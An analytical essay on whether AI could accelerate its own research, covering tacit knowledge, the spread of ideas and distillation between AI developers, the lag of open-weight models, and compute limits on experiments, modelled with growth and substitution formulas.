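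Training a large AI model also depends on know-how that papers only partly explain. Google's paper on its PaLM language model (2022) reports that the model's error jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a version saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped a few hundred batches of data. Training on the same batches from a different starting point caused no jump, so bad data alone wasn't the cause. Like the laser builders, the team had a remedy that worked but couldn't fully explain why.

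Meta did something close to what Collins recommends. When it released its OPT models in 2022, it also published its engineers' logbook, and its paper reports at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. OpenAI withheld these details deliberately, but outsiders have difficulty distinguishing such secrecy from skill that the developers couldn't have written down.

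Companies also compete hard for one another's researchers, which suggests that researchers take valuable knowledge with them when they move. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That figure comes from a competitor, and even if it is exact, it doesn't show what Meta wanted to buy. Researchers also bring general talent and knowledge of which experiments failed, and neither is a skill that is hard to put into words.

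Measuring the unwritten part would require comparing laboratories that had the same documents and compute, where only some had hired people from the leading developer. Nobody seems to have done this. My best guess is that most of the know-how is detail that nobody has written up, since the work happens in code, logs and messages. An AI system working inside the laboratory could read all of these.

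### What copying gets round

The main reply is that copying a trained AI worker also copies its unwritten skill. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that people can't effectively store or transfer by entirely impersonal means. That has been true of human skill, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model's skill by copying the weights.

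If one copy of an AI model knew how much grease to use, a thousand other copies could have the same skill without visiting Moscow to learn it. The weights file can also preserve the skill for as long as somebody keeps the file and a computer that can run it, so the last few dozen experts in a field would no longer have to find apprentices to pass it on.

But the model has to acquire the skill first, and a recording may not be enough. A film of the Glasgow experiment might show how a physicist wipes the thread but not how hard he presses. If no record contains that information, the model needs to practise with real equipment or do without the skill.

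Unwritten skill also has to be transferred again when a developer replaces a model with a better one. The old weights generally won't fit a new design, so the developer has to train the new model from data, which can include the old model's work. This should be easier than a human apprenticeship because the old model can provide millions of demonstrations, but the new model can learn only what they show.

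A copy that works on a particular project learns things the other copies don't know. After a month in one factory, it may have learned that a certain valve sticks in cold weather. Its developer can pass this on to the other copies, but the fact is of little use in factories without that valve.

### Hayek's shopkeeper

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek used knowledge of this kind to argue against central planning. He said that no planner could know everything an efficient economy depends on, because that knowledge is scattered among many people. One person knows about a half-empty lorry, another about surplus stock. He concluded that decisions should be left to those people.

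In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI would weaken this case. AI can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from transcripts or eye movements, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn this from its sales data.

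Software took over some local decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. This example doesn't show how much of good managers' knowledge the software missed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model shows what else central control requires. Suppose a company has two cafés, and either headquarters or the local managers can own them. Let g be the factor by which coordinating the two cafés raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let a be the fraction of that effort's uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. The part of a manager's incentive that depends on ownership is then proportional to

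- g/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- 1/6 + a/2 if the managers own them

Central ownership gives managers a stronger incentive if g > 1 + 3a. Headquarters' incentive is also stronger under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make it the better arrangement. If a is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

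g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N+1)/(N−1))

For 100 cafés and the same a of 0.2, the conditions require g to be above 12 if headquarters can follow only 10 of them, but about 1.2 is enough if AI lets it follow all 100. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better at lower values of g.

This argument assumes that the managers' knowledge can be moved. If it can't, then under the same model it is better to leave the cafés with their managers, in line with Hayek's view. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will be hard to move. People are still better than machines at many tasks that need dexterity, such as buttoning a shirt, and they often cope better with rare cases for which there is little data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these advantages to shrink, but this is a forecast, and most of their early evidence concerns ordinary information technology.

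Copying AI workers offers another way around Hayek's problem. A company could put a copy in every café instead of sending each café's knowledge to headquarters. The copies would all arrive with the same general skill, but each would still have to learn about its own customers.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice helps people with hands-on work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

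Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be meaningful. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

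The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The novices may have failed because the models couldn't pass on tacit knowledge, but the evidence for this is limited. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a text can't explain. These ratings are the participants' own opinions, though, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

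Other results don't fit the idea that unwritten skill was the obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. AI seemed to help most with that task. It helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials, even though people can write that knowledge down.

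The trial also tested how well novices follow AI advice, not how well trained scientists use it or how well robots do the work. AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Delay, ceiling or slower growth

In AI research itself, reliance on unwritten skill seems mainly to cause delays, because most of the work leaves a record. Missing details still make extra experiments necessary, which reduces the constant δ in the growth equation but doesn't stop progress from accelerating.

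Unwritten skill puts a ceiling on progress if it leaves AI with an essential task that it can neither do nor practise, like the missing tasks in Tadepalli's model. This seems more likely in biology or chipmaking than in software, because those fields need people or robots to handle materials. The ceiling would rise if robots could practise the work and record what they did. In software, the unwritten skill most likely to set a ceiling is probably the judgement needed to choose a research direction, because there are few clear examples of success to learn from.

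The problem might get worse as AI improves because, according to Collins, a developing science keeps producing new experiments that nobody fully understands yet. That could change whether growth accelerates. But if AI systems run the experiments on computers, they acquire the know-how as they work, and their developer can keep a complete record. There is no obvious reason why learning from that record should get much harder with each doubling of efficiency.

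Where people still do the hands-on work, the time they need to learn a new technique won't fall just because ideas arrive faster. If a technique takes a week to teach, a laboratory can easily keep up with one new technique a month, but if AI produces ten a month, its staff would need ten weeks of training every month. More teachers and trainees would help, but people would have to train them too, so progress in those fields could be limited by how fast people learn.

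## How fast ideas spread between AI developers and through the economy

Even when someone has written an idea down in full, other people still have to hear about it, get access to it and put it to use. Economists call this process diffusion. Rivals that don't learn what an AI laboratory has found have to rediscover it. The economy gains little from the laboratory's products if hospitals and factories don't adopt them, but the laboratory can still use its own ideas immediately.

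### How discoveries reach rivals

The simplest channel is publication. Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and its competitors built their language models on it. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People who download a model get its capabilities, but usually not its training data or the records of failed experiments. Researchers who change employers take some of that know-how with them.

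A rival can also learn from a model it can't download, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers usually call this distillation, although the word originally meant training on the probabilities a model gives to every possible output.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies'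 strategy.

These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and China rejects them. Not all the details fit, since the agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. The general claim is still plausible because distillation is cheap and effective. American companies may do it too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

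Developers can block these channels by keeping their methods secret or limiting access to their best models. OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Even a rival that learns a method may lack the compute to use it.

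### The lag of open models

The usual measure of how quickly rivals catch up is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged about three months since 2023 on its capabilities index. In May 2026, it found an average of four months since January.

For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which both came out five months earlier.

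Epoch AI's two reports also give the gap in points, 7 in the earlier report and 8 in the later one, but these figures aren't comparable. In the earlier report, 7 points was equivalent to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, while in the later edition of the index those two models are less than 3 points apart.

More recent measurements don't show a clear trend. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, so compute isn't the only thing determining the lag.

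The lag also depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry finds a longer lag on cybersecurity than on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model GLM-5.2 trailed by about 4 months on narrow cyber tasks and 7 months on longer ones. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the cybersecurity gap may be closing.

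The differences may arise partly because developers can train for well-known tests. If open-weight developers do this more, the general index makes them look closer than they are.

Release dates can also give a misleading picture of the lag. A closed developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, which makes the true lag longer than the measured one. But Alibaba releases many open models and keeps its best ones closed, so the lag of its open models overstates how far behind the company is.

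### Copying or rediscovery

Some laboratories would make the same discoveries at about the same time even if nothing leaked, because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire people with similar training. A lag of three or four months therefore doesn't show that ideas spread that quickly.

Often outsiders know part of an idea but not all of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outside scientists knew the general design but not the details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on the same day DeepMind published its full method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimates it needed about half the compute.

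The academics copied an outline and rediscovered much of the rest. They had also learned that the problem was solvable, which probably spared them a lot of doubt. Something similar seems to have happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024, and several competitors followed within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks after the announcement.

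If a hint is enough for other developers to reproduce an idea, keeping the details secret does little to protect it. But a developer can withhold even the hint by not announcing the discovery.

Anthropic's new defences could help distinguish copying from rediscovery. If they work as well as Anthropic estimates and open-weight developers depend on Claude's answers, the lag should grow for models trained after October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days shows no such growth, but this is weak evidence because Moonshot could have collected its data earlier or used other companies' models.

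### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI asks how companies with so much less compute stay so close to the leading developers. It tests whether a method helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot, because if both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

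Developers with less compute probably can't make up for it just by having better ideas of their own. DeepSeek has found important ways to save compute, and a shortage of compute gives such companies a reason to try risky designs. But experiments need compute too, and the richer laboratories pay junior researchers about twice as much. Google and OpenAI produced both transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

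Copying published or leaked ideas helps, but OpenAI and Google can copy DeepSeek as easily as DeepSeek can copy them, particularly when DeepSeek publishes its weights. Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't rely only on copying other developers' methods.

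Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation, because it works mainly from the stronger model to the weaker. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic is right about the number of exchanges and each contained 10,000 tokens.

Distillation transfers narrow skills better than broad knowledge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, R1 scored 97.3% and a much smaller model distilled from it scored 92.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same small model scored 49.1%. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of skills by a factor of several, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

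The figures in Epoch AI's index fit this guess fairly well. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 11 times less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5, and released it about six months later with a score 2 points lower. The lower score accounts for a factor of about 1.3, if better algorithms and more compute raise the index equally. Six months of general progress accounts for another factor of 1.7, if efficiency triples each year. That leaves a factor of about five for distillation, Moonshot's own ideas and any waste on OpenAI's side. Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so this last factor could easily be three or eight instead of five.

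### Four developers that share nothing

Even complete secrecy would do less damage to progress than one might expect. Suppose AI does all the research, and G developers share the world's compute equally but keep every discovery to themselves. Each has C/G of the compute, so each one's growth rate is

Ȧ/A = δ(C/G)^λ A^(λ−β) = G^(−λ) × δC^λ A^(λ−β)

This is the growth rate of a single project with all the compute, multiplied by G^(−λ). With four developers and λ = 0.5, the factor is 4^(−0.5), so each developer progresses half as fast as the single project would. In the accelerating case from earlier, this moves the asymptote from about 40 months to 81, the same shift as when every discovery took twice as long.

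Secrecy doesn't change the exponent λ−β, so progress still accelerates if it would have in a single project. The delay could be much longer if λ is higher. With the λ of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use, each of the four developers would move at only a seventh of the speed of a single project, because a λ that high means researchers help one another a great deal.

A leading developer also loses less speed than the others. If λ = 0.5, a developer with half of all the compute keeps about 71% of the speed of a single combined project.

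In practice, ideas do spread between developers, who publish papers, hire one another's staff and distil one another's models. If ideas take four months to reach rivals, each developer still has its own new ideas and everyone's ideas that are more than four months old. The calculation also holds total compute fixed, but four competing companies might attract more investment than one.

### Could one project pull ahead?

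In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog they shared about how easily ideas would spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI good enough at improving itself to overtake everyone else, perhaps within weeks or less. He expected rivals to have trouble using that project's insights, because AI systems with different designs can't simply exchange parts, so he thought a modest lead could be decisive.

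Hanson thought that useful knowledge consists mostly of many small improvements made by many organisations. A project that didn't share or trade improvements with others would have to do without theirs, so projects that did would outgrow it. He accepted that AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but expected that growth to be spread across many companies.

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast efficiency improves compared with how fast ideas leak. A rival four months behind has half the leader's efficiency if efficiency doubles every four months, but only about a thousandth if it doubles every 12 days, because the rival is then ten doublings behind. The rival's own AI researchers could shorten the lag by speeding up its copying, but not much below three months if training a new model still took that long.

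So far, the evidence favours Hanson. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied one of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's index, just behind another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On a different index, the lead changed hands again in November. Distillation also partly answers Yudkowsky's point about incompatible designs, because one model can learn from another's answers even if their internal parts have nothing in common.

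But rivals can't distill a model they can't access. If a developer kept its best model for internal research, they might not even know it existed. Epoch AI adds that developers with more compute can run more AI researchers, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute didn't. This matters little while AI speeds up research only modestly. A close race in 2026 doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was describing what happens once AI does most of the research, and no company has reached that point.

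### How long the rest of the world takes

New technologies have historically taken decades to spread through the wider economy. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. They estimate that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

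The average lag fell from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about 15 years for personal computers. Part of this fall could be an artefact of the data, which end in 2003 and so can't show a 50-year lag for personal computers, which were invented in the 1970s. But newer technologies do seem to reach most countries faster.

A technology can arrive in a country without coming into wide use there, however. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon they first adopt a technology, but had fallen further behind in how widely they use it. Oral rehydration salts seem to fit this pattern.

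A constant lag in adopting new technology lowers a company's productivity but not its growth rate. Suppose the best technology improves by 2% a year and a typical company is 15 years behind. The company is about 26% less productive than it would be with the best technology, but its productivity still grows by 2% a year.

If automated research suddenly raises growth at the frontier to 30% a year, a company that adopts ideas 15 years late will spend the next 15 years adopting ideas from before the change. Its productivity will rise by about a third in that time, while productivity at the frontier rises about 50-fold. The company's own growth will then jump to 30% a year, so the lag delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. Software that people can buy online should spread faster than this, but a new factory design might not.

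### What a user needs first

Ideas take time to spread partly because users have to understand them before applying them. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends on what the company already knows. For example, a bakery's staff could read a paper on training language models and get nothing from it.

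Cohen and Levinthal concluded that companies do research partly to be able to learn from other people's research. Leaked findings can therefore encourage research, since only a company with research of its own can use them. They can also discourage it, as economists usually worried, because a company can't keep all the benefits of its work. Data on about 1,700 business units of American manufacturers supported their conclusion, as the units did more research in fields where outside knowledge was harder to absorb.

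This may help explain why MiniMax and Zhipu AI run so many experiments even though they can copy others. It also means falling behind can be self-reinforcing, because a company that stops doing research in a field may later be unable to judge whether a new idea in that field matters.

AI could supply some of the missing understanding, since a bakery can ask a language model to explain the paper. But someone at the bakery would still have to recognise that the paper was worth asking about and decide what to change, and the bakery might need new equipment.

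Diane Coyle argues in *Why are New Ideas Getting Harder to Use?* that infrastructure also determines which ideas people in a given place can use productively. People pass on skills through personal contact, which depends on roads, railways and cables built long ago for other reasons. A clinic with an unreliable internet connection can't depend on an AI that runs in a distant data centre, however cheap the AI is. Better software doesn't remove these limits, although richer countries can do so over years by building better infrastructure.

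### Firms' use of AI

The share of American firms using AI has also been rising, according to regular Census Bureau surveys.

But using AI doesn't always bring gains that managers can see. In the survey of executives mentioned earlier, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment.

Use of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision, can grow very quickly inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, use was worth $23,000 a day, about twice as much as in September.

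These dollar figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how much they gain from them, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the share of firms that use AI at all. Still, adoption isn't slow when the typical user increases their use by more than half in a month.

### Is implementation the bottleneck?

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, doubts that a large increase in AI-generated ideas would lead to an economic boom. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* starts from the fact that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth stayed weak. If growth were weak because ideas had become harder to find, AIs that do research would be the right remedy.

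EIG relies on the study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which found that research spending yields as many patents as it used to, and that ideas still help the firms that have them grow about as much as before. But a downward trend in growth now affects all firms, whatever their ideas. EIG suggests several possible causes, including ideas spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower growth of the labour force, and large companies using political connections to hold back competitors.

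The link between ideas and firm growth hasn't weakened, as it should have if firms had become worse at turning their own ideas into growth. The evidence therefore fits better with ideas staying inside the firms that have them, or with a cause unrelated to ideas, than with a general failure to implement ideas. EIG acknowledges that the study doesn't identify the cause and that its own list contains only possible causes.

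The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith argues that nobody can steal Zeiss's method because no single person knows all of it. It consists of many small tricks that different employees use, some without realising. AI might itself remove some of these obstacles.

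He suggests that a company trying to catch up could record its own workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors. AI could then look for small improvements, try them out and repeat the process quickly. If this worked, weaker firms would close the gap with the leaders much faster.

In this scenario, the weaker firm mostly has to rediscover the leader's tricks rather than copy them, because Zeiss has no reason to hand over its recordings. Rediscovery should still be quicker than decades of trial and error, though each trial with real materials takes time. Smith notes that faster catching up could also make companies less willing to innovate, since they would keep an advantage for a shorter time.

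A reader of EIG's article replies more simply that AIs can pass on a whole body of knowledge in seconds by sharing weights. That can spread skill, but it doesn't help a company that can't get a building permit. AI workers might help more with another of EIG's possible explanations, slow growth of the labour force. If that is holding firms back, workers who can be copied would help directly.

### One adopter or millions

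Economic growth depends on millions of organisations adopting new ideas, but an intelligence explosion inside one laboratory requires only that laboratory to adopt them. Its staff understand the technology, have strong reasons to use it, and can install a better AI researcher by replacing a file.

Even AI laboratories may not automate research as soon as they can. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between research that AI could do and research that it does, because companies may keep employing people for a while out of habit or because regulators require it. But a laboratory that waited too long would risk losing to a competitor, whereas a hospital rarely loses patients by waiting.

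Slow adoption of AI elsewhere in the economy can still limit how much compute the laboratory can buy, because customers' payments help to fund its chips. How much this matters depends on r.

If r is above 1, software progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and the laboratory needs only enough money to run those chips until the acceleration is well under way. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. Most customers would barely have reorganised their work by then, but investors could cover the cost in the meantime.

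If r is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips gradually slows down, and steady progress requires more compute every year. Let g be the growth rate of compute. For the growth rate of efficiency in the equation above to stay constant, C^λ has to grow as fast as A^(β−λ), which gives

long-run growth rate of A = λg/(β−λ)

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5 times as fast as compute. If compute grows by 2% a month, efficiency eventually grows by about 5% a month.

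In this case, the pace of adoption matters a great deal. Investors can pay for more chips for a few years in the hope of future sales, and are now doing so. Epoch AI notes that research costs are the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable. But investors can't increase their spending forever without returns, so eventually compute can grow only about as fast as the revenue that pays for it. A laboratory in this position would still depend on how quickly slow-moving customers, such as hospitals and factories, adopt AI.

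## Experiments need compute, which cannot be copied

A laboratory needs chips to test its AI researchers' ideas as well as to run the researchers themselves.

Stockfish, a free chess program, shows how such testing works on a small scale. Developers propose changes to its code, and the project tests each change by having the altered program play a long series of games against the existing one. If the altered version does better, the project adopts the change. The change is non-rival, since everyone who downloads the program can benefit from it, but the test games used computer time that was then unavailable for other work.

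Research on language models works similarly but costs far more. Suppose an engineer thinks that a small change to the transformer would make training more efficient. Theory rarely settles the question, so the team trains two small models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors. This test uses the same number of chips whether or not the change helps. If it does help, the team tries it again on larger models, because some improvements disappear as models grow.

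Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and each test occupies 100 of them for a day. It can run 100 tests a day. If it makes ten times as many copies of its AI researcher, it gets ten times as many proposals but can still run only 100 tests a day. The extra copies can help by picking the best 100 proposals from a longer list or by designing tests that need fewer chips. People disagree about how much this can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

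### How OpenAI used its compute in 2024

Experiments seem to take up most of the compute that AI companies use for research and development. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 10%, went to the final training runs of the models it released.

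The largest of those runs was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low figures imply a cost of $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the total, so the main finding doesn't depend much on these guesses.

The total is less certain. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the end of the year. They also spread $1 billion of research compute over several years, which Epoch AI took to mean $2 billion spent in 2024.

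MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu AI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is hard to estimate.

The rest of the money paid for experiments in the narrow sense, but also for generating training data and for models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu point out that spending overstates how much calculation experiments involve, because chips sit idle more often between short test runs than during one long training run. But idle chips still cost money, so a shortage of compute would limit experiments anyway.

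### Researchers and experiments in one formula

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe production from two inputs. For research it is

R = [aL^ρ + (1−a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

- R is research effort.
- L is research labour, both human and AI.
- E is compute for experiments.
- a is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments.

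The number ρ is σ on a different scale. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1, and positive when σ is above 1.

Choose units so that L and E both equal 1 at the start, which makes R equal 1 as well. Then hold E fixed and add researchers. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the labour term vanishes and R approaches

(1−a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. An unlimited number of researchers would then produce less than six times the original research effort.

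| σ | ρ | R with 100 times the labour | R with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

The ceilings depend heavily on a, and 0.5 is only a convenient assumption. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a is roughly labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With a = 1/3, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

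These are also ceilings on research effort, not on the speed of progress. The growth equation becomes

Ȧ/A = δR^λ / A^β

With λ = 0.5, a sixfold rise in R makes discoveries only about 2.4 times as frequent. In the earlier example, 100 times the research labour cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency from 4 months to about 12 days. With ρ = −0.2 and fixed compute for experiments, the same increase in labour would cut it only to about seven weeks, which is still a large acceleration.

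### When the loop still accelerates

If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to R = L^a E^(1−a). There is no ceiling, but each 1% more labour adds only a% to research effort. When AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, so with E fixed the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(aλ−β). Progress accelerates only if

aλ/β > 1

The threshold for r is therefore 1/a instead of 1. It is 2 if a is one half, and 3 if a is one third. The central estimates of r for AI software in the earlier table run from 0.83 to 1.89, so all of them are below both thresholds, although the upper ends of several ranges exceed 2.

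(The lowest of those estimates, 0.83 for computer chess, already includes experiments to some extent. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that it measures research effort in Stockfish by the number of tests run, and the other estimates in the article count authors.)

With σ below 1, things get worse as researchers multiply. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%:

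s = aL^ρ / [aL^ρ + (1−a)E^ρ]

At the start s equals a, but it falls towards zero as L grows. Progress accelerates only while s × r is above 1, so with E fixed the acceleration must eventually end. After that, R barely rises while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. The only exception is a negative β, which would mean each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. In that case a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without AI.

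If σ is above 1, researchers can eventually replace most experiments. The condition for lasting acceleration is again r > 1, and a fixed supply of compute for experiments only slows progress. So a shortage of chips can delay or prevent an explosion, depending on σ.

### Two answers from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, though not all of them for the whole period.

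The method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute per employee. If it needs compute and people in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. For a company that minimizes its costs, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

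In the baseline version, E is the amount of research compute. Its price fell sharply over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, and with a = 0.5, 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the research effort, even with no extra compute.

The alternative version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the best models. It therefore divides a company's research compute by its training compute to estimate how many near-full-size experiments the company could run. By this measure, experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if researchers were a poor substitute for them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically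 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

So depending on the version, the same purchases look like companies rushing to buy something cheap or reluctantly paying for something expensive.

The standard errors, which allow for guesswork in the data, are 0.66 for the baseline version and 0.42 for the alternative, giving approximate 95% ranges of 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. These ranges don't overlap, so the choice of version matters more than the statistical noise within each. The error estimates are unreliable because the data cover only four companies.

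Whitfill and Wu's frontier results are, as they say, qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but their baseline estimate of σ = 2.58 is less secure. It falls to 1.49, with an error large enough to include 1, when they use only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculate the price of compute differently. The ceiling implied by 0.89 is about 325 times, so the practical difference from σ = 1 would be small for a long time.

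### What the purchases can't show

The study's weakest number is its estimate of research compute. Companies don't publish this figure, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. But Epoch AI's figures suggest OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs.

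This kind of error wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the calculation depends on how compute per employee changes, and multiplying every figure by the same number doesn't affect that. But if the ratio drifted over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

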